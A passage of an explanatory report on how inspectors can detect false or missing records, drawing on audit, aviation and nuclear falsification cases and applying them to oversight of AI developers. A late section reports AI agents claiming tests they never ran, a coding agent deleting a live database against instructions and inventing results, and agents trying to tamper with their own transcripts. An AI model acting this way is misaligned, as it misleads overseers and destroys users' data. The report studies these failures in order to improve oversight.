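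The firm agreed to pay $12 million and Borgers $2 million, and the SEC permanently barred both from auditing public companies. Their clients had to find new auditors.

A reader who looked at only one year's file could have found everything in order, with a meeting, a set of tests and two approvals. A software comparison with the previous year's file would have shown almost at once that little had changed except the dates. But some repetition is normal in audits, so someone would still have had to ask the staff about the meetings.

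The case also shows that inspectors can be dishonest. The outside checkers faked these records, and their clients' investors could not see the files. If an AI reader produced the evidence for a safety audit, a regulator would need to be able to see what it had searched and perhaps rerun some of the searches.

### Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion

Wirecard was a German payments company that joined the DAX, the index of Germany's largest listed companies, in 2018. It claimed to earn much of its profit through partner firms in Asia. It said a trustee kept the money from this business in bank accounts on its behalf, which gave Wirecard a reason for not holding the cash in its own name.

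EY audited Wirecard for about a decade and approved its accounts each year through 2018. The Financial Times reported in June 2020 that, from 2016 to 2018, EY hadn't asked a Singapore bank directly about accounts that supposedly held up to €1 billion. EY had instead relied on documents and screenshots from a trustee and from Wirecard. Singapore later charged a director of a trustee firm with falsifying letters about the balances.

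The first serious warnings came from outside the audit. In January 2019, the Financial Times published allegations of forged contracts, based on a whistleblower's documents. Germany's financial regulator responded by temporarily banning bets against Wirecard's shares and filing a criminal complaint against two of the paper's journalists. Wirecard eventually hired another audit firm, KPMG, to investigate, and KPMG reported in April 2020 that it couldn't verify about €1 billion of the cash.

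By then the money had supposedly moved to two banks in the Philippines. When EY checked the balances for the 2019 accounts, both banks said that Wirecard wasn't a customer and that the documents were false. On 18 June 2020, Wirecard announced that EY couldn't confirm €1.9 billion, about a quarter of the company's balance sheet. Four days later Wirecard admitted that the money probably didn't exist, and it filed for insolvency that week.

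The fraud may have been elaborate and involved several parties around the world, as EY said, but it ended within days of someone asking the right bank a direct question. In 2023, Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other businesses of public interest.

An AI that read all of Wirecard's files before 2020 might have found odd messages between the people involved. It would also have found balance letters that matched the ledger, but it couldn't have told from them that the accounts were empty. The trustee looked independent, but it was part of the arrangement that EY needed to check.

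### Who pays the auditor

The company pays for its own audit and can replace an auditor it finds too difficult. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act tried to reduce this pressure on auditors by giving the hiring decision to a committee of independent directors and banning auditors from selling many other services to the same client. The company still pays the auditor, as it will under the Illinois Act.

The best evidence that it matters how auditors are paid comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid the private auditors who measured their emissions. For a random group of factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements.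 Later they added a bonus for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported many factories as just below the legal limit when their true emissions were above it. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment introduced all the changes at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from payment. The repeat measurements probably helped a lot, and they are harder to arrange for a past event, such as a committee meeting held last spring.

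Some evidence also supports public inspection. Some foreign governments have blocked the PCAOB from inspecting auditors in their countries, even when those auditors' clients sold shares in the United States. In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016), Lamoreaux compared auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it couldn't. The auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its controls. Countries that block inspectors may differ in other ways, so this evidence is weaker than the experiment.

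The inspection results support the same conclusion, but only weakly. BDO USA, one of the six largest US firms, had deficiencies in 86% of its inspected audits in 2023, then 60% and then 34%, according to Ho and Flook. Repeated public criticism may have pushed it to improve, but there is no similar uninspected firm to compare it with. BF Borgers was also subject to PCAOB inspection but still faked its audit papers.

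Independence should extend to the tools an inspector uses. Auditors may use work by a company's own staff only if those people are competent and reasonably objective, and competence does not make up for a lack of objectivity. An inspector who borrows the developer's own AI agents, as AI Frontiers suggests she might, should check whether they meet the same two conditions.

### Without a bank to ask

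Some safety procedures do have outside witnesses. A red-teaming contractor has its own copies of the contract, invoices and perhaps transcripts, and the inspector can write to it directly. If the developer rents its processors, the cloud company could confirm how many were running on a given night, though perhaps not what they were doing. The inspector should choose whom to ask, find the contact details herself, and check how much each witness depends on the developer. A contractor that earns most of its income from one AI company may be a less reliable witness than a bank, as Wirecard's trustee was.

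Much of an AI developer's safety and security work has no outside witness. Employees often attack the model on the company's own machines, and the log of who opened the weights is on its servers. For red-teaming, repeating some of the attacks is probably the best substitute for outside confirmation, and it tests the result as well as the paperwork. For weight security, the inspector can ask an engineer to request access without a second approver and see whether the system blocks the request. That tests the control on the day of the visit, but the inspector has only the developer's logs for the months before it.

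A deployment review is the hardest case, because the inspector cannot repeat the meeting. The inspector could ask each committee member separately, before they see the minutes again, which report they read and who objected to what. It is harder for several people to invent matching answers than for one person to write false minutes. But if they all work for the developer, their answers are still evidence from inside the company.

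## What have aviation's records and inspections caught and missed?

Aircraft makers and repair firms record each job as they do it, and an inspector who doubts an entry can often open up the aircraft and look. Aviation therefore has many cases where someone compared the records with the actual work.

### Signing for the work

A mechanic usually works from a task card, which lists the steps of one job, and signs beside each step after finishing it. In airline maintenance, a licensed mechanic or an approved repair firm then certifies that the aircraft can fly again. If a mistake in a job could endanger the aircraft, US rules require someone who didn't do the work to inspect it.

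Aircraft factories use a similar system. *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the one at Boeing's 737 plant in Renton, Washington. Workers record each finished step in a central computer system, and some steps also need a quality inspector's approval. The software blocks the final sign-off until staff have completed the earlier steps and cleared every recorded defect. But if nobody enters a piece of work, the software can't block the sign-off over it.

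Aviation keeps records on individual parts. The NTSB traced one 737 panel from the Malaysian factory that made it on 24 March 2023 to a plant in Kansas, where Spirit AeroSystems builds fuselages for Boeing, and then to Renton. Records from the Kansas plant show that the panel's seal was out of tolerance by a hundredth of an inch. The panel later fell off in flight because four bolts were missing.

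The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, can't inspect everything itself, so it authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to make certain checks and approvals on its behalf, although the manufacturer still pays them. A 2015 settlement required Boeing to set up internal audits of its unit of these employees. Boeing's own quality inspectors are responsible for checking ordinary factory work. The FAA had assigned only five inspectors to 737 production when the panel reached Renton.

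### Four missing bolts

On 5 January 2024, a door plug blew out of Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 at about 14,800 feet as the plane climbed out of Portland, Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries, and the crew landed safely. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening for an exit the airline doesn't need. Four bolts normally stop it from sliding up and out of its fittings, and one of the two lower bolts would have been enough to hold it.

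The NTSB found none of the damage that the bolts would have left if they had torn out. It did find faint outlines of washers, so the bolts had once been installed. Spirit's records showed them in place on 28 July 2023. Boeing then opened the plug at Renton so that Spirit's workers could reach five faulty rivets.

Opening the plug disturbed work that Spirit had already completed and inspected, so Boeing's rules required a removal record. That record would have cancelled the earlier approval, listed the steps for refitting the bolts and required a new inspection. Boeing searched all its systems and found no such record, so the investigators had to reconstruct the work from other evidence.

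| September 2023 | What happened | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | Boeing staff find the faulty rivets | Defect record and repair order |
| 17th | A note tells staff to write a removal record first if they need to remove anything | Message tracker |
| 18th, 07:00 | A note reports that a mechanic is opening the "door" | Message tracker |
| 18th, second shift | A technician finds the plug lying open on a stand and straps it up | Interview |
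| 19th, about 18:39 | The plug is closed, with no bolts in the three visible positions | Photograph in a text message |
| 20th | An inspector gives final approval for the surrounding area | Production record and interview |

Badge logs showed that the manager of the door team, a team lead and three other members were at the fuselage on the morning of the 18th. None of them had ever opened a plug, and the colleague who usually did it was on leave. Nobody who gave a statement or interview admitted to knowing who had opened the plug or who had finally closed it. Security video might have shown who they were, but Boeing kept it for only 30 days.

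An AI reader could have noticed the problem more than three months before the accident. It would have had to compare the message about opening the "door" with the list of removal records, and to know that this fuselage had a plug rather than an exit door, which opens with a handle. Boeing's own staff were confused about this. The team lead recalled that the manager first asked him to open a "mid door" and later said it was "probably a plug".

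The inspector who gave final approval on the 20th told the NTSB that she hadn't looked at the aircraft. She had checked that every listed step of the rivet repair had a signature. An AI reader that only checked for signatures would have made the same mistake.

Signatures on the rivet repair had already been wrong once. On 6 September, a mechanic and a quality inspector working for Spirit both recorded that they had replaced the rivets. Boeing's inspectors looked at the fuselage the same day and found the rivets "just painted over". Spirit later explained that the mechanic had confused the aircraft with another. The second signature added little because it came from the same firm and repeated the error.

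People can claim more than even good evidence supports. In June 2024, a senior Boeing executive told reporters that "we know the move crew closed the plug", referring to the workers who prepare aircraft to leave the factory. At an NTSB hearing in August, she said she had based this on the interview transcripts, then agreed that they didn't show who had closed the plug.

A search of Boeing's production system found removal records for 62 other occasions on which staff had opened or removed a plug. The search couldn't find openings that staff hadn't recorded, so the physical inspections were much better evidence. The FAA ordered checks of the plugs on 171 aircraft, and every aircraft inspected had its bolts.

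### Warnings in the audit files

Boeing had known for years that staff sometimes failed to create removal records. Its instructions for these records were more than 50 pages long and listed more exceptions than cases that required a record. Boeing revised the instructions 11 times between 2013 and 2023 and issued 12 alerts about them from 2020 to 2023. From 2018 to 2023, 16 regulatory compliance cases referred to the instructions, including nine that Boeing had disclosed voluntarily.

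The FAA's routine audits missed this pattern. In the year to September 2023, its inspectors completed 76 audits at Renton and recorded 68 alleged violations, none of which mentioned the removal instructions. The NTSB concluded that the FAA's record systems couldn't identify repeated problems with a particular process. The FAA also normally destroyed its records of violations five years after closing a case.

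AI should be good at connecting scattered complaints about one document. But the FAA and Boeing both knew about the problem, and the FAA had accepted each of Boeing's attempts to fix it, so a better search would have helped only if somebody had then insisted on a fix that worked.

In a new FAA audit of 737 production after the accident, Boeing failed 33 of 89 product audits and Spirit failed seven of 13, according to New York Times figures in Axios' *Boeing 737 Max production plagued by numerous problems, FAA audit finds* (2024). BusinessLIVE's *Boeing 737 failed 33 of 89 FAA tests, reports show* (2024) reported that one of Boeing's failures concerned the door plug. The FAA's head, Mike Whitaker, said the problems went beyond "paperwork issues" to how workers managed their tools and the order in which they did the work. An inspector on the factory floor can see such problems directly.

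The counts don't show how serious each failure was, and the FAA withheld further details because its investigation was still open. The counts also can't show whether production had become worse, since the FAA was probably inspecting more closely than before.

### Tests that may not have happened

The 787 case of 2024 had the opposite problem, because the records listed tests that workers may never have done. The tests were meant to confirm that electricity could flow safely between the wings and the fuselage. According to The Spokesman-Review's *FAA investigating whether Boeing falsified 787 inspection reports*, a worker noticed an "irregularity" and told his manager, who told senior executives. Flying reported that Boeing found employees had recorded required tests as complete without doing them.

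Boeing informed the FAA in April. The FAA then began investigating whether the inspections had taken place and whether employees had falsified records, according to NPR's *FAA is investigating Boeing for apparent missed inspections on 787 Dreamliner* (2024). Boeing said its engineers saw no immediate risk to flights, according to Daily Sabah's *FAA opens new probe into troubled Boeing over 787 inspection doubts*. The company began re-inspecting the aircraft still in production.

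An insider gave the first warning, as in many financial frauds. Once the worker had spoken up, Boeing could inspect the aircraft directly, so the false entries did less damage than false records of an unrepeatable event would have.

### Signed for, but not fitted

On 11 May 1996, a fire broke out among boxes of chemical oxygen generators in the hold of ValuJet Flight 592, and the plane crashed in Florida's Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. These steel cylinders supply oxygen to passengers' emergency masks and can reach about 500 °F once a spring-loaded mechanism sets them off. SabreTech, a repair firm in Miami, had removed the generators from two other ValuJet aircraft.

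The FAA's *ValuJet592 Accident Report* (2022) includes the NTSB's findings and conclusions. The second of seven steps on ValuJet's work card for removing a generator was to cap the firing pin if the generator was still live. The generators went into the hold without caps, and the shipping ticket described them as empty. The NTSB concluded that caps would very likely have prevented the accident and that false maintenance entries are a serious threat to aviation safety.

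Prosecutors alleged that two mechanics had signed for caps they never fitted and had instead cut, tied or taped the cords that could set the generators off. The Los Angeles Times (1999) reported that prosecutors also accused SabreTech's maintenance director of pressing staff to sign for skipped work, a practice known as "pencil whipping". A jury acquitted the director and one mechanic, and the other mechanic fled before trial.

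An AI reader could have compared the signed cards with SabreTech's records of buying and stocking caps. If the firm had no caps, the signatures had to be false. The card also omitted the eighth step in the aircraft's maintenance manual, which was to store or dispose of the generator safely. A mechanic could have followed every step on the card without making the old generators safe to throw away.

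### Evidence from flights and crews

Airlines learn what happens on ordinary flights from more than the forms that crews and mechanics complete. In flight-data monitoring, for example, they download recordings of speed, height and control movements and use software to look for unusual events. This can reveal an approach that was too fast even if the pilots didn't report it, or a difficulty that many crews have at the same airport.

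The recordings cover only what the sensors measure. The plug on Flight 1282 had moved upwards by fractions of an inch on earlier flights, but the data from those flights showed no related pressure problem. The NTSB couldn't rule out a small leak that the pressurisation system had compensated for.

Some airlines also put trained observers in the cockpit on normal flights, in what is called a line operations safety audit. The observers note hazards, the crew's mistakes and how the crew deals with them, and the airline promises not to use the notes to discipline anyone. Observers can spot habits, such as running through a checklist from memory, that seem too ordinary to report and leave no unusual data. But crews may be more careful while someone is watching.

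Voluntary reports are more useful for learning why something went wrong. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers can report mistakes and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the FAA. NASA removes the names, and the FAA generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation, though crimes and accidents don't qualify. The reports can't measure how common a problem is, because people choose what to report.

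Putting NASA between the worker and the regulator probably matters, since staff may not trust a system their employer runs. Most of the Boeing workers the NTSB interviewed knew about the company's internal reporting system, but few had used it. One team lead didn't believe it kept reports anonymous.

### Do audited airlines have fewer accidents?

The International Air Transport Association (IATA), a trade body for airlines, runs an audit called IOSA that covers more than 900 standards. Airlines that pass join a public registry, which had 440 members in December 2024, according to IATA's *Fact Sheet Safety Audits*. The table compares accidents per million flights, with figures from IATA (2023) in the first two rows and IATA (2026) in the last.

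| Period | Airlines on the registry | Other airlines |
|---|---|---|
| From 2005 to the 2023 announcement | 1.40 | 3.49 |
| 2022 | 0.70 | 2.82 |
| 2025 | 0.98 | 2.55 |

A gap this large over almost two decades is unlikely to be chance. But the comparison can't establish that the audit standards improve safety, although IATA says it does. IATA requires its members to pass the audit, which is voluntary for most other airlines. An airline with modern aircraft, plenty of money and a strict national regulator is more likely to seek and pass the audit, and would probably have had fewer accidents anyway.

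Accident rates also vary by region. Africa's rate in 2025 was 7.86 per million flights, compared with 1.32 worldwide, according to Cyprus Mail's *Flying remains the safest form of long distance travel* (2026). If airlines in places with high accident rates are less likely to be on the registry, the audit will look more effective than it is.

Passing the audit evidently doesn't make an airline as safe as a typical IATA member. IATA's 2025 safety report (2026) lists 30 accidents in 2025 among airlines on the registry and 21 among IATA members, so at least nine of the 30 involved audited airlines outside IATA. These airlines made up less than a quarter of the registry at the end of 2024. The same subtraction gives only one such accident in 2024, so 2025 may have been unusual.

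Studying countries that begin requiring the audit would be more informative, because some of their airlines would not have volunteered. Researchers could compare accident rates before and after the change with those in similar countries. They might have to wait many years for an answer, because accidents are rare.

### What an AI inspector can borrow

One of Boeing's planned fixes for the door plug is a device, designed with Spirit, that stops workers from fitting the wall panel over an unsecured plug, even if nobody reads the records. The bolts will also hang from cords when removed, so that a missing bolt is easy to see. An AI developer could similarly have its release software reject any weights whose hash doesn't match the approved version.

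Aviation's rules on keeping records would also suit AI developers. Boeing keeps its production records and tracker messages for the life of the aircraft plus ten years, and the NTSB relied on both. An AI developer could keep the tickets and messages related to each model for as long as the model is in use, which the Illinois Act doesn't explicitly require. A neutral body could receive confidential reports from AI developers' staff, as NASA does in aviation, because the dismissals at OpenAI may have made staff reluctant to approach an inspector directly.

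Aviation's stable procedures are harder to copy. Boeing was building at least 30 of these aircraft a month at Renton, with the same steps each time, but the process failed on a rare job. According to its records, staff had opened plugs on only six aircraft at the plant from 2022 until the accident aircraft arrived. Much of an AI developer's work is similarly non-routine, because each new model can bring new tests, new safeguards and sometimes a new version of the framework. An AI reader would therefore have fewer normal cases to compare with a suspicious one.

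Re-inspection is also less useful for AI than for aircraft. An inspector can attack a saved checkpoint again, much as Boeing could repeat the electrical tests on the 787s, but the weights contain no record of who has had access to them.

Aviation has also had decades of accidents to learn from, and an independent agency with legal powers to investigate them. The NTSB could hold a public hearing on Boeing's records, and it cut off the company's access to new investigative information after Boeing released some without permission. METR's investigators at OpenAI had only the access that the company agreed to give them, but they knew that an attack had taken place. Somebody who secretly copies a model's weights may leave no obvious damage for investigators to start from.

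## Can false or missing records be detected?

An inspector can often expose a false record if the event it describes should have left traces that the writer couldn't control. The inspector is much less likely to succeed when one party controls every trace or when the important discussion went unrecorded. Investigators of the Alaska Airlines accident could work backwards from four missing bolts, but an inspector of an AI developer will usually start with files that look complete and have to decide how far to believe them.

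### Five ways to mislead an inspector

In the invented Heron example, a committee approved the release on 18 March and the company went ahead with it on 22 March. The release could have gone wrong in at least five other ways.

| Problem | How it could happen with Heron | Audit claim it defeats |
|---|---|---|
| Invented event | The committee never met, but an assistant wrote minutes for it | Occurrence |
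| Backdated record | The chair approved the release on 24 March and dated the approval 18 March | Timing |
| Token exercise | Testers reworded the same ten easy prompts 400 times | None if the report describes the test honestly; accuracy if it calls the test thorough |
| Selective omission | Staff filed the successful retest and left out one that failed | Completeness |
| Unrecorded channel | Committee members argued in a private messaging app and put only the result in the ticket | Completeness |

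An invented meeting is the easiest of these to catch, because a real one leaves calendar invitations, opened documents and people who remember it. Backdating is harder to spot because the approval did happen, so most of its traces are genuine. The inspector needs a timestamp that the chair couldn't change, such as the mail server's, or a contradiction in the text. For example, an approval dated 18 March that mentions a checkpoint created on 19 March must be false or altered.

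Records have gaps when a company leaves out a test or when staff communicate through unrecorded channels. The omitted test still used processors and may appear in the scheduling software, but a conversation on private phones may leave nothing on the company's systems. If a company carries out a procedure only for show, the records will be complete and genuine, so the inspector has to judge the quality of the work.

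### Rounds that nobody walked

Operators at nuclear power plants regularly walk round the equipment and log its condition. On 1 March 1992, a shift superintendent at the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire compared one operator's log with records from the plant's card-operated doors. The operator had written "SAT", for satisfactory, beside some areas that he hadn't entered. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission warned other plants about the case in *Information Notice No. 92-30* (1992).

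The comparison worked because the security department ran the doors for its own purposes, and the card system made its entries automatically. It also took little skill, since the superintendent only had to match a name, a place and a time. Other plants soon tried it. Checks at Millstone found that several operators hadn't completed the rounds they had logged. Random comparisons at Oyster Creek exposed more false entries, but checks at Haddam Neck found none.

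By October 1993, at least 30 sites had found one or more discrepancies between door records and logs, according to the NRC (1993). This figure doesn't show how common false entries were, because it includes sites that found only one discrepancy. Some discrepancies may also have been innocent, for example if an operator followed a colleague through an open door.

Door records can confirm only that somebody was there. In January 1992, two technicians at the Vogtle plant in Georgia tested part of the system that shuts down the reactor. They didn't follow the procedure properly and then made up the calibration data. A door record would probably have supported their account. Similarly, an AI developer's compute log can show that a test ran on a certain night, but not that anyone recorded the results honestly.

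The inspections also found rounds done only as a formality. Some operators finished much faster than managers expected. When a shift required several rounds, operators were generally thorough on the first and much less careful on the second. At one plant, managers found that nobody could reasonably complete the rounds in the time allowed. An AI developer that gives its testers one night to repeat two weeks of attacks would put them under the same pressure. An inspector should ask who set the deadline before blaming the person who signed the report.

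### Copied measurements at Sellafield

British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL) made pellets of mixed plutonium and uranium oxide, known as MOX, at its Sellafield site in England. A laser measured the diameter of every pellet. As an extra check for the customer, workers then measured about 5% of the accepted pellets by hand and typed the results into a spreadsheet.

On 20 August 1999, a member of the quality control team noticed similar figures for successive batches. Workers had copied some of the data from earlier spreadsheets, according to POST's *Mixed Oxide Nuclear Fuel (MOX)*, a briefing for the UK Parliament. Four of the plant's five shifts had some involvement.

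Two pellets can easily have the same diameter, but two long lists of pellet diameters shouldn't match in order. If any two readings have a one-in-ten chance of matching, the chance that 20 in a row match is one in 10^20. An investigator who found such a run could be almost certain, without a second source of evidence, that the readings had been copied.

The investigator has to look for the right kind of repetition. Green Action's *Critique of NII Report on British Nuclear Fuels MOX Fuel Quality Control* (2000) quotes an admission by Britain's nuclear inspectorate that its statistical analysis missed one falsified lot, because somebody had copied a large block of figures from one spreadsheet to a different position in another. Green Action, a campaign group in Kyoto, was fighting the use of the fuel in Japan, so its wider criticism of the inspectorate is partisan. A program that compares every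 block with every other block would find copying in any position. The inspectorate's 392 lots make about 77,000 pairs of spreadsheets, which a computer could compare quickly.

Kansai Electric, the Japanese customer, used another method, comparing the hand measurements for each lot with the laser's readings for all the pellets in it. A random sample should have roughly the same spread as the whole lot, but Kansai identified 16 lots with especially large differences. It also reported that when a pellet measured the wrong size, workers had turned it 90 degrees to get a better reading. A search for copied figures would not have found these readings, because they were real measurements that had been recorded selectively.

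BNFL initially estimated that workers had falsified data for 11 lots, but an internal investigation raised this to 22, The Independent reported. BNFL had also insisted that the problem affected only fuel still in Britain, but by 16 December the inspectorate was telling Japanese officials that it affected four of the eight fuel assemblies already in Japan. An inspector who finds one false record should therefore widen the search before accepting the company's estimate of how far the problem extends.

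The inspectorate couldn't establish a motive. It blamed tedious work, a badly designed workplace and a computer system that was easy to manipulate, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The workers may also have thought the check was pointless. Energy minister Helen Liddell told Parliament that the laser had already measured every pellet and that the fuel was safe to use (Hansard 2000). Staff at an AI developer may be most tempted to fake the checks they consider redundant.

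In one case, a computer error destroyed measurements for nuclear fuel going to Germany, and the next shift copied old data to fill the gap. The operator of the German reactor later shut it down and replaced the fuel rods. Staff would have less reason to falsify data if procedures let them report a loss without automatic punishment.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose that before opening the files, an inspector thinks there is a 90% chance that a required safety review took place. If it did, there is a 95% chance of a clean record, meaning one with no gaps or contradictions. If it didn't, there is a 20% chance that somebody produced a clean record anyway.

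In 1,000 such cases, 900 reviews take place, and 855 of them have clean records. Of the 100 that don't take place, 20 have clean records. The inspector therefore sees 875 clean records, of which 855 are true, so a clean record raises her confidence that the review took place from 90% to about 98%.

If forgery becomes so easy that 80% of the skipped reviews have clean records, she sees 935 clean records, of which the same 855 are true. Her confidence rises only to about 91%.

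| Inspector's confidence that the review took place | Forgery is hard (20%) | Forgery is easy (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the record | 90% | 90% |
| After a clean record | 98% | 91% |
| After a missing or faulty record | 36% | 69% |

A missing record is less suspicious when forgery is easy, as in the bottom row, because most people who skipped a review would have forged the paperwork. A gap is therefore more likely to result from ordinary carelessness.

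These percentages are invented, and the results depend heavily on the starting figure. An inspector who begins at 50% would reach 83% if forgery is hard and only 54% if it is easy.

The same calculation is quicker with odds. A 90% chance is odds of 9 to 1. A clean record multiplies those odds by 95/20, or 4.75, which gives about 43 to 1. If forgery is easy, it multiplies them by only 95/80, or about 1.19, which gives about 11 to 1.

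The inspector should multiply the odds again for each extra document only if the documents could be false independently of one another. If a ticket, a set of minutes and a thank-you message to attendees were independent, three multiplications by 4.75 would bring the odds to about 965 to 1. But if one assistant wrote all three, an assistant who had faked the ticket would almost certainly have faked the others to match. The three documents together are then only slightly stronger evidence than the ticket alone, and the inspector's confidence should stay near 98%, or 91% if forgery is easy. The two signatures for the rivets on Flight 1282's aircraft had this weakness.

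A separate source is much more valuable. Suppose the building's landlord runs the door system, and its records have a 90% chance of showing the committee members together if they met and a 10% chance if they didn't. A record showing them together would multiply the odds that they met by nine. Even if forgery is easy, the inspector's confidence would rise from 91% to about 99%.

### Cheaper forgeries and cheaper checks

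Forgers used to have to work hard to keep false records consistent. Ten false documents form 45 pairs that could contradict each other, and 50 form 1,225. A language model can write all 50 from one invented timeline, imitate each supposed author's style and check the results for contradictions.

Most public evidence of AI forgery concerns much simpler documents. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that AppZen, which sells software for checking expense claims, had found that AI-made receipts made up about 14% of fraudulent documents submitted that September, compared with none in 2024. AppZen benefits if companies worry about fake receipts, and its figure can't include any that fooled its software. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how well AI can fake a whole set of safety records, or how often an AI reader would detect the forgery.

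Forging records has become cheaper, and so has checking them, but probably not by as much. Writing 50 short documents with a language model would probably cost a few dollars, a tiny fraction of what METR's investigators spent on computing to read the records of the Hugging Face attack. The forger can also test the file on an AI reader, correct whatever it flags, and repeat this until it flags nothing.

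Rehearsing a forgery doesn't help it match a record that the forger can't see. The BNFL workers could have used a short program, without any AI, to generate new and plausible diameters for every lot, and the search for repeated figures would have missed the forgery. But to pass Kansai's comparison, they would also have had to match the laser readings for the same lot. An inspector should therefore get at least one source that the developer doesn't control, and shouldn't announce which comparisons she plans to make.

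Detecting whether AI wrote a document would not help much. Honest employees also use language models to draft tickets and summarise meetings, so AI-written minutes may describe a meeting that really took place.

### The dispute over Delve

Delve is a start-up that sells compliance software. Many of its customers want a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor assesses a company's controls over matters such as security and privacy. In 2026, a writer using the name DeepDelver, who claimed to be a former client, accused Delve of producing fake compliance.

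According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), DeepDelver alleged that audit conclusions existed before the periods they covered had ended. Reports allegedly rated controls as effective even though evidence of access reviews, logging or incident tests was missing. In *Delve*, the first part of the accusations, DeepDelver also claimed that the company Delve hosted web pages listing security measures that customers had never put in place.

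Delve denies this, arguing in its *Response to Misleading Claims* that reports resemble one another because customers adopt the same standard controls. It described its "pre-filled" board minutes and forms as templates that help teams document their work. Delve also said that independent audit firms, not Delve, issue the reports. The founders called the accusations a smear campaign based on cherry-picked screenshots.

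The start-up accelerator Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, which one founder described as "parting ways", according to *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech. The newspaper reported the fraud allegations without verifying them, and they remain unproven.

Delve's argument about templates is somewhat persuasive. Repeated pellet diameters were strong evidence of copying because the diameters should differ from lot to lot. But standard wording appears in both honest and dishonest reports, so it is weak evidence of dishonesty. The allegation about dates is easier to test, because the auditors' files should show when someone first wrote each conclusion.

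A set of results can also be suspicious even when each result is plausible on its own. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a commentary for companies that rely on these reports, recommends scrutiny when dozens or hundreds of organisations all report zero incidents. Suppose 80% of honest companies have no incident in a given period. The chance that 50 honest companies chosen at random all have none is 0.8^50, or about one in 70,000. An AI reader with access to several developers' files could look for the same pattern, such as red-team exercises that never find anything.

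Templates can produce false records even when everyone is honest. If a safety review form already contains the words "the committee discussed the risks and approved the release", the record will be false whenever something else happened and staff didn't edit the text. An inspector should ask for the blank form and give weight only to what people added.

### Tests that an AI agent only claimed to run

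AI agents now write code, run tests and report the results, so a record may be false even if no person falsified it. In April 2025, the nonprofit Transluce described how an early version of OpenAI's o3 model often claimed to have run code, sometimes on its own laptop, although it had no tool for doing so. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a Replit coding agent had deleted a live database against his instructions, invented data and misreported test results.

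Newer models may do this less. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that when it removed the images from a set of questions about charts, o3 still answered confidently 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. The test was artificial, and both models are old by late-2026 standards. Still, an agent that made up even 1% of its results would produce 100 false entries in 10,000 tests.

False reports of this kind are hard for an inspector to detect because they can occur without any person intending to deceive. If the engineer who pasted the agent's summary into the ticket believes it, interviewing her won't reveal that it is false.

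The remedy is to take test results from the test software instead of the agent's summary. A testing program can record when it started, which checkpoint it loaded, every answer it received and whether it finished. An AI reader can compare this output with the agent's summary and reject any claimed test that has no output. The agent must not be able to edit the output, since some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack wanted to tamper with their own transcripts. Tamper-evident logs can reveal such edits if the test software records the output before the agent can change it.

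### Conversations that leave no record

US brokerage firms must keep their business messages for at least three years. In December 2021, JPMorgan's brokerage arm agreed to pay the SEC $125 million because staff, including managers, had discussed business by text message, WhatsApp and personal email, and the firm hadn't kept the messages. In September 2022, 16 Wall Street firms agreed to pay the SEC more than $1.1 billion in total for similar failures. The firms had gathered messages from the personal phones of a sample of staff, which showed how common the practice was.

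The SEC didn't have to prove that the messages concealed a fraud, because failing to keep them was itself a violation. A safety agreement could include the same rule. An inspector who finds that a committee regularly discussed releases on a private app would then have a violation to report, even if she recovered none of the messages.

Google's own chat software deleted evidence in the antitrust cases against the company. Employees' one-to-one chats disappeared after 24 hours unless someone switched the history on. Google left that choice to employees even after it had a legal duty to preserve relevant messages. In March 2023, Judge James Donato found that Google had failed to take reasonable steps to keep the chats. The jury in Epic Games's case was told it could assume the lost messages would have been bad for Google, and in December it decided in Epic's favour.

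Judge Amit Mehta was more lenient in a separate case about internet search. He ruled against Google in August 2024 and criticised how far it had gone to avoid leaving a paper trail, but did not penalise it for the deleted chats. If the penalty for deletion is uncertain, a company may reasonably expect to lose less by deleting a message than by letting an investigator read it.

Mehta also criticised Google for having employees copy lawyers into sensitive emails. Legal privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. An AI developer has good reasons to ask lawyers about its obligations before a release, but it could also include them in ordinary safety discussions to withhold those discussions from an inspector. The inspector can ask for a list of withheld documents with their dates, authors and general subjects. An AI reader could then find, for example,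 that lawyers had joined almost every discussion of one dangerous finding but hardly any discussions of other findings. A neutral lawyer would still have to read the documents to decide whether they were really privileged.

Self-censorship leaves even less evidence, because nobody deletes or falsifies anything. Homewood and colleagues list it among the practical obstacles to compliance reviews. An engineer who expects an inspector to read her messages might write "call me" instead of "this result worries me". An AI system reading the messages could count such phrases or notice that a team's messages fell from 200 to 20 in the week before a release. But colleagues also call each other because it is quicker, and the team may have spent that week in one room. A sudden drop in messages is therefore a reason to ask questions, but only weak evidence of self-censorship.

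### Remedies outside the files

The cheapest remedy for deleted messages is to require developers to keep them. The rules could ban automatic deletion in every channel where staff discuss a model's testing, security or release, and treat a missing mandatory record as a violation in itself. However, stored messages can leak, and employees who know their messages will be kept for years may become more careful about what they write.

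Interviews can recover some of what people didn't write down. Homewood and colleagues note that employees may tell a reviewer about problems they hadn't shared with senior managers. They are probably more likely to do so in private. A good interviewer would ask for details that weren't in the official file, such as who joined a meeting late. Identical wording from five people would be more worrying than a few differences between their answers, which are normal because honest people forget things.

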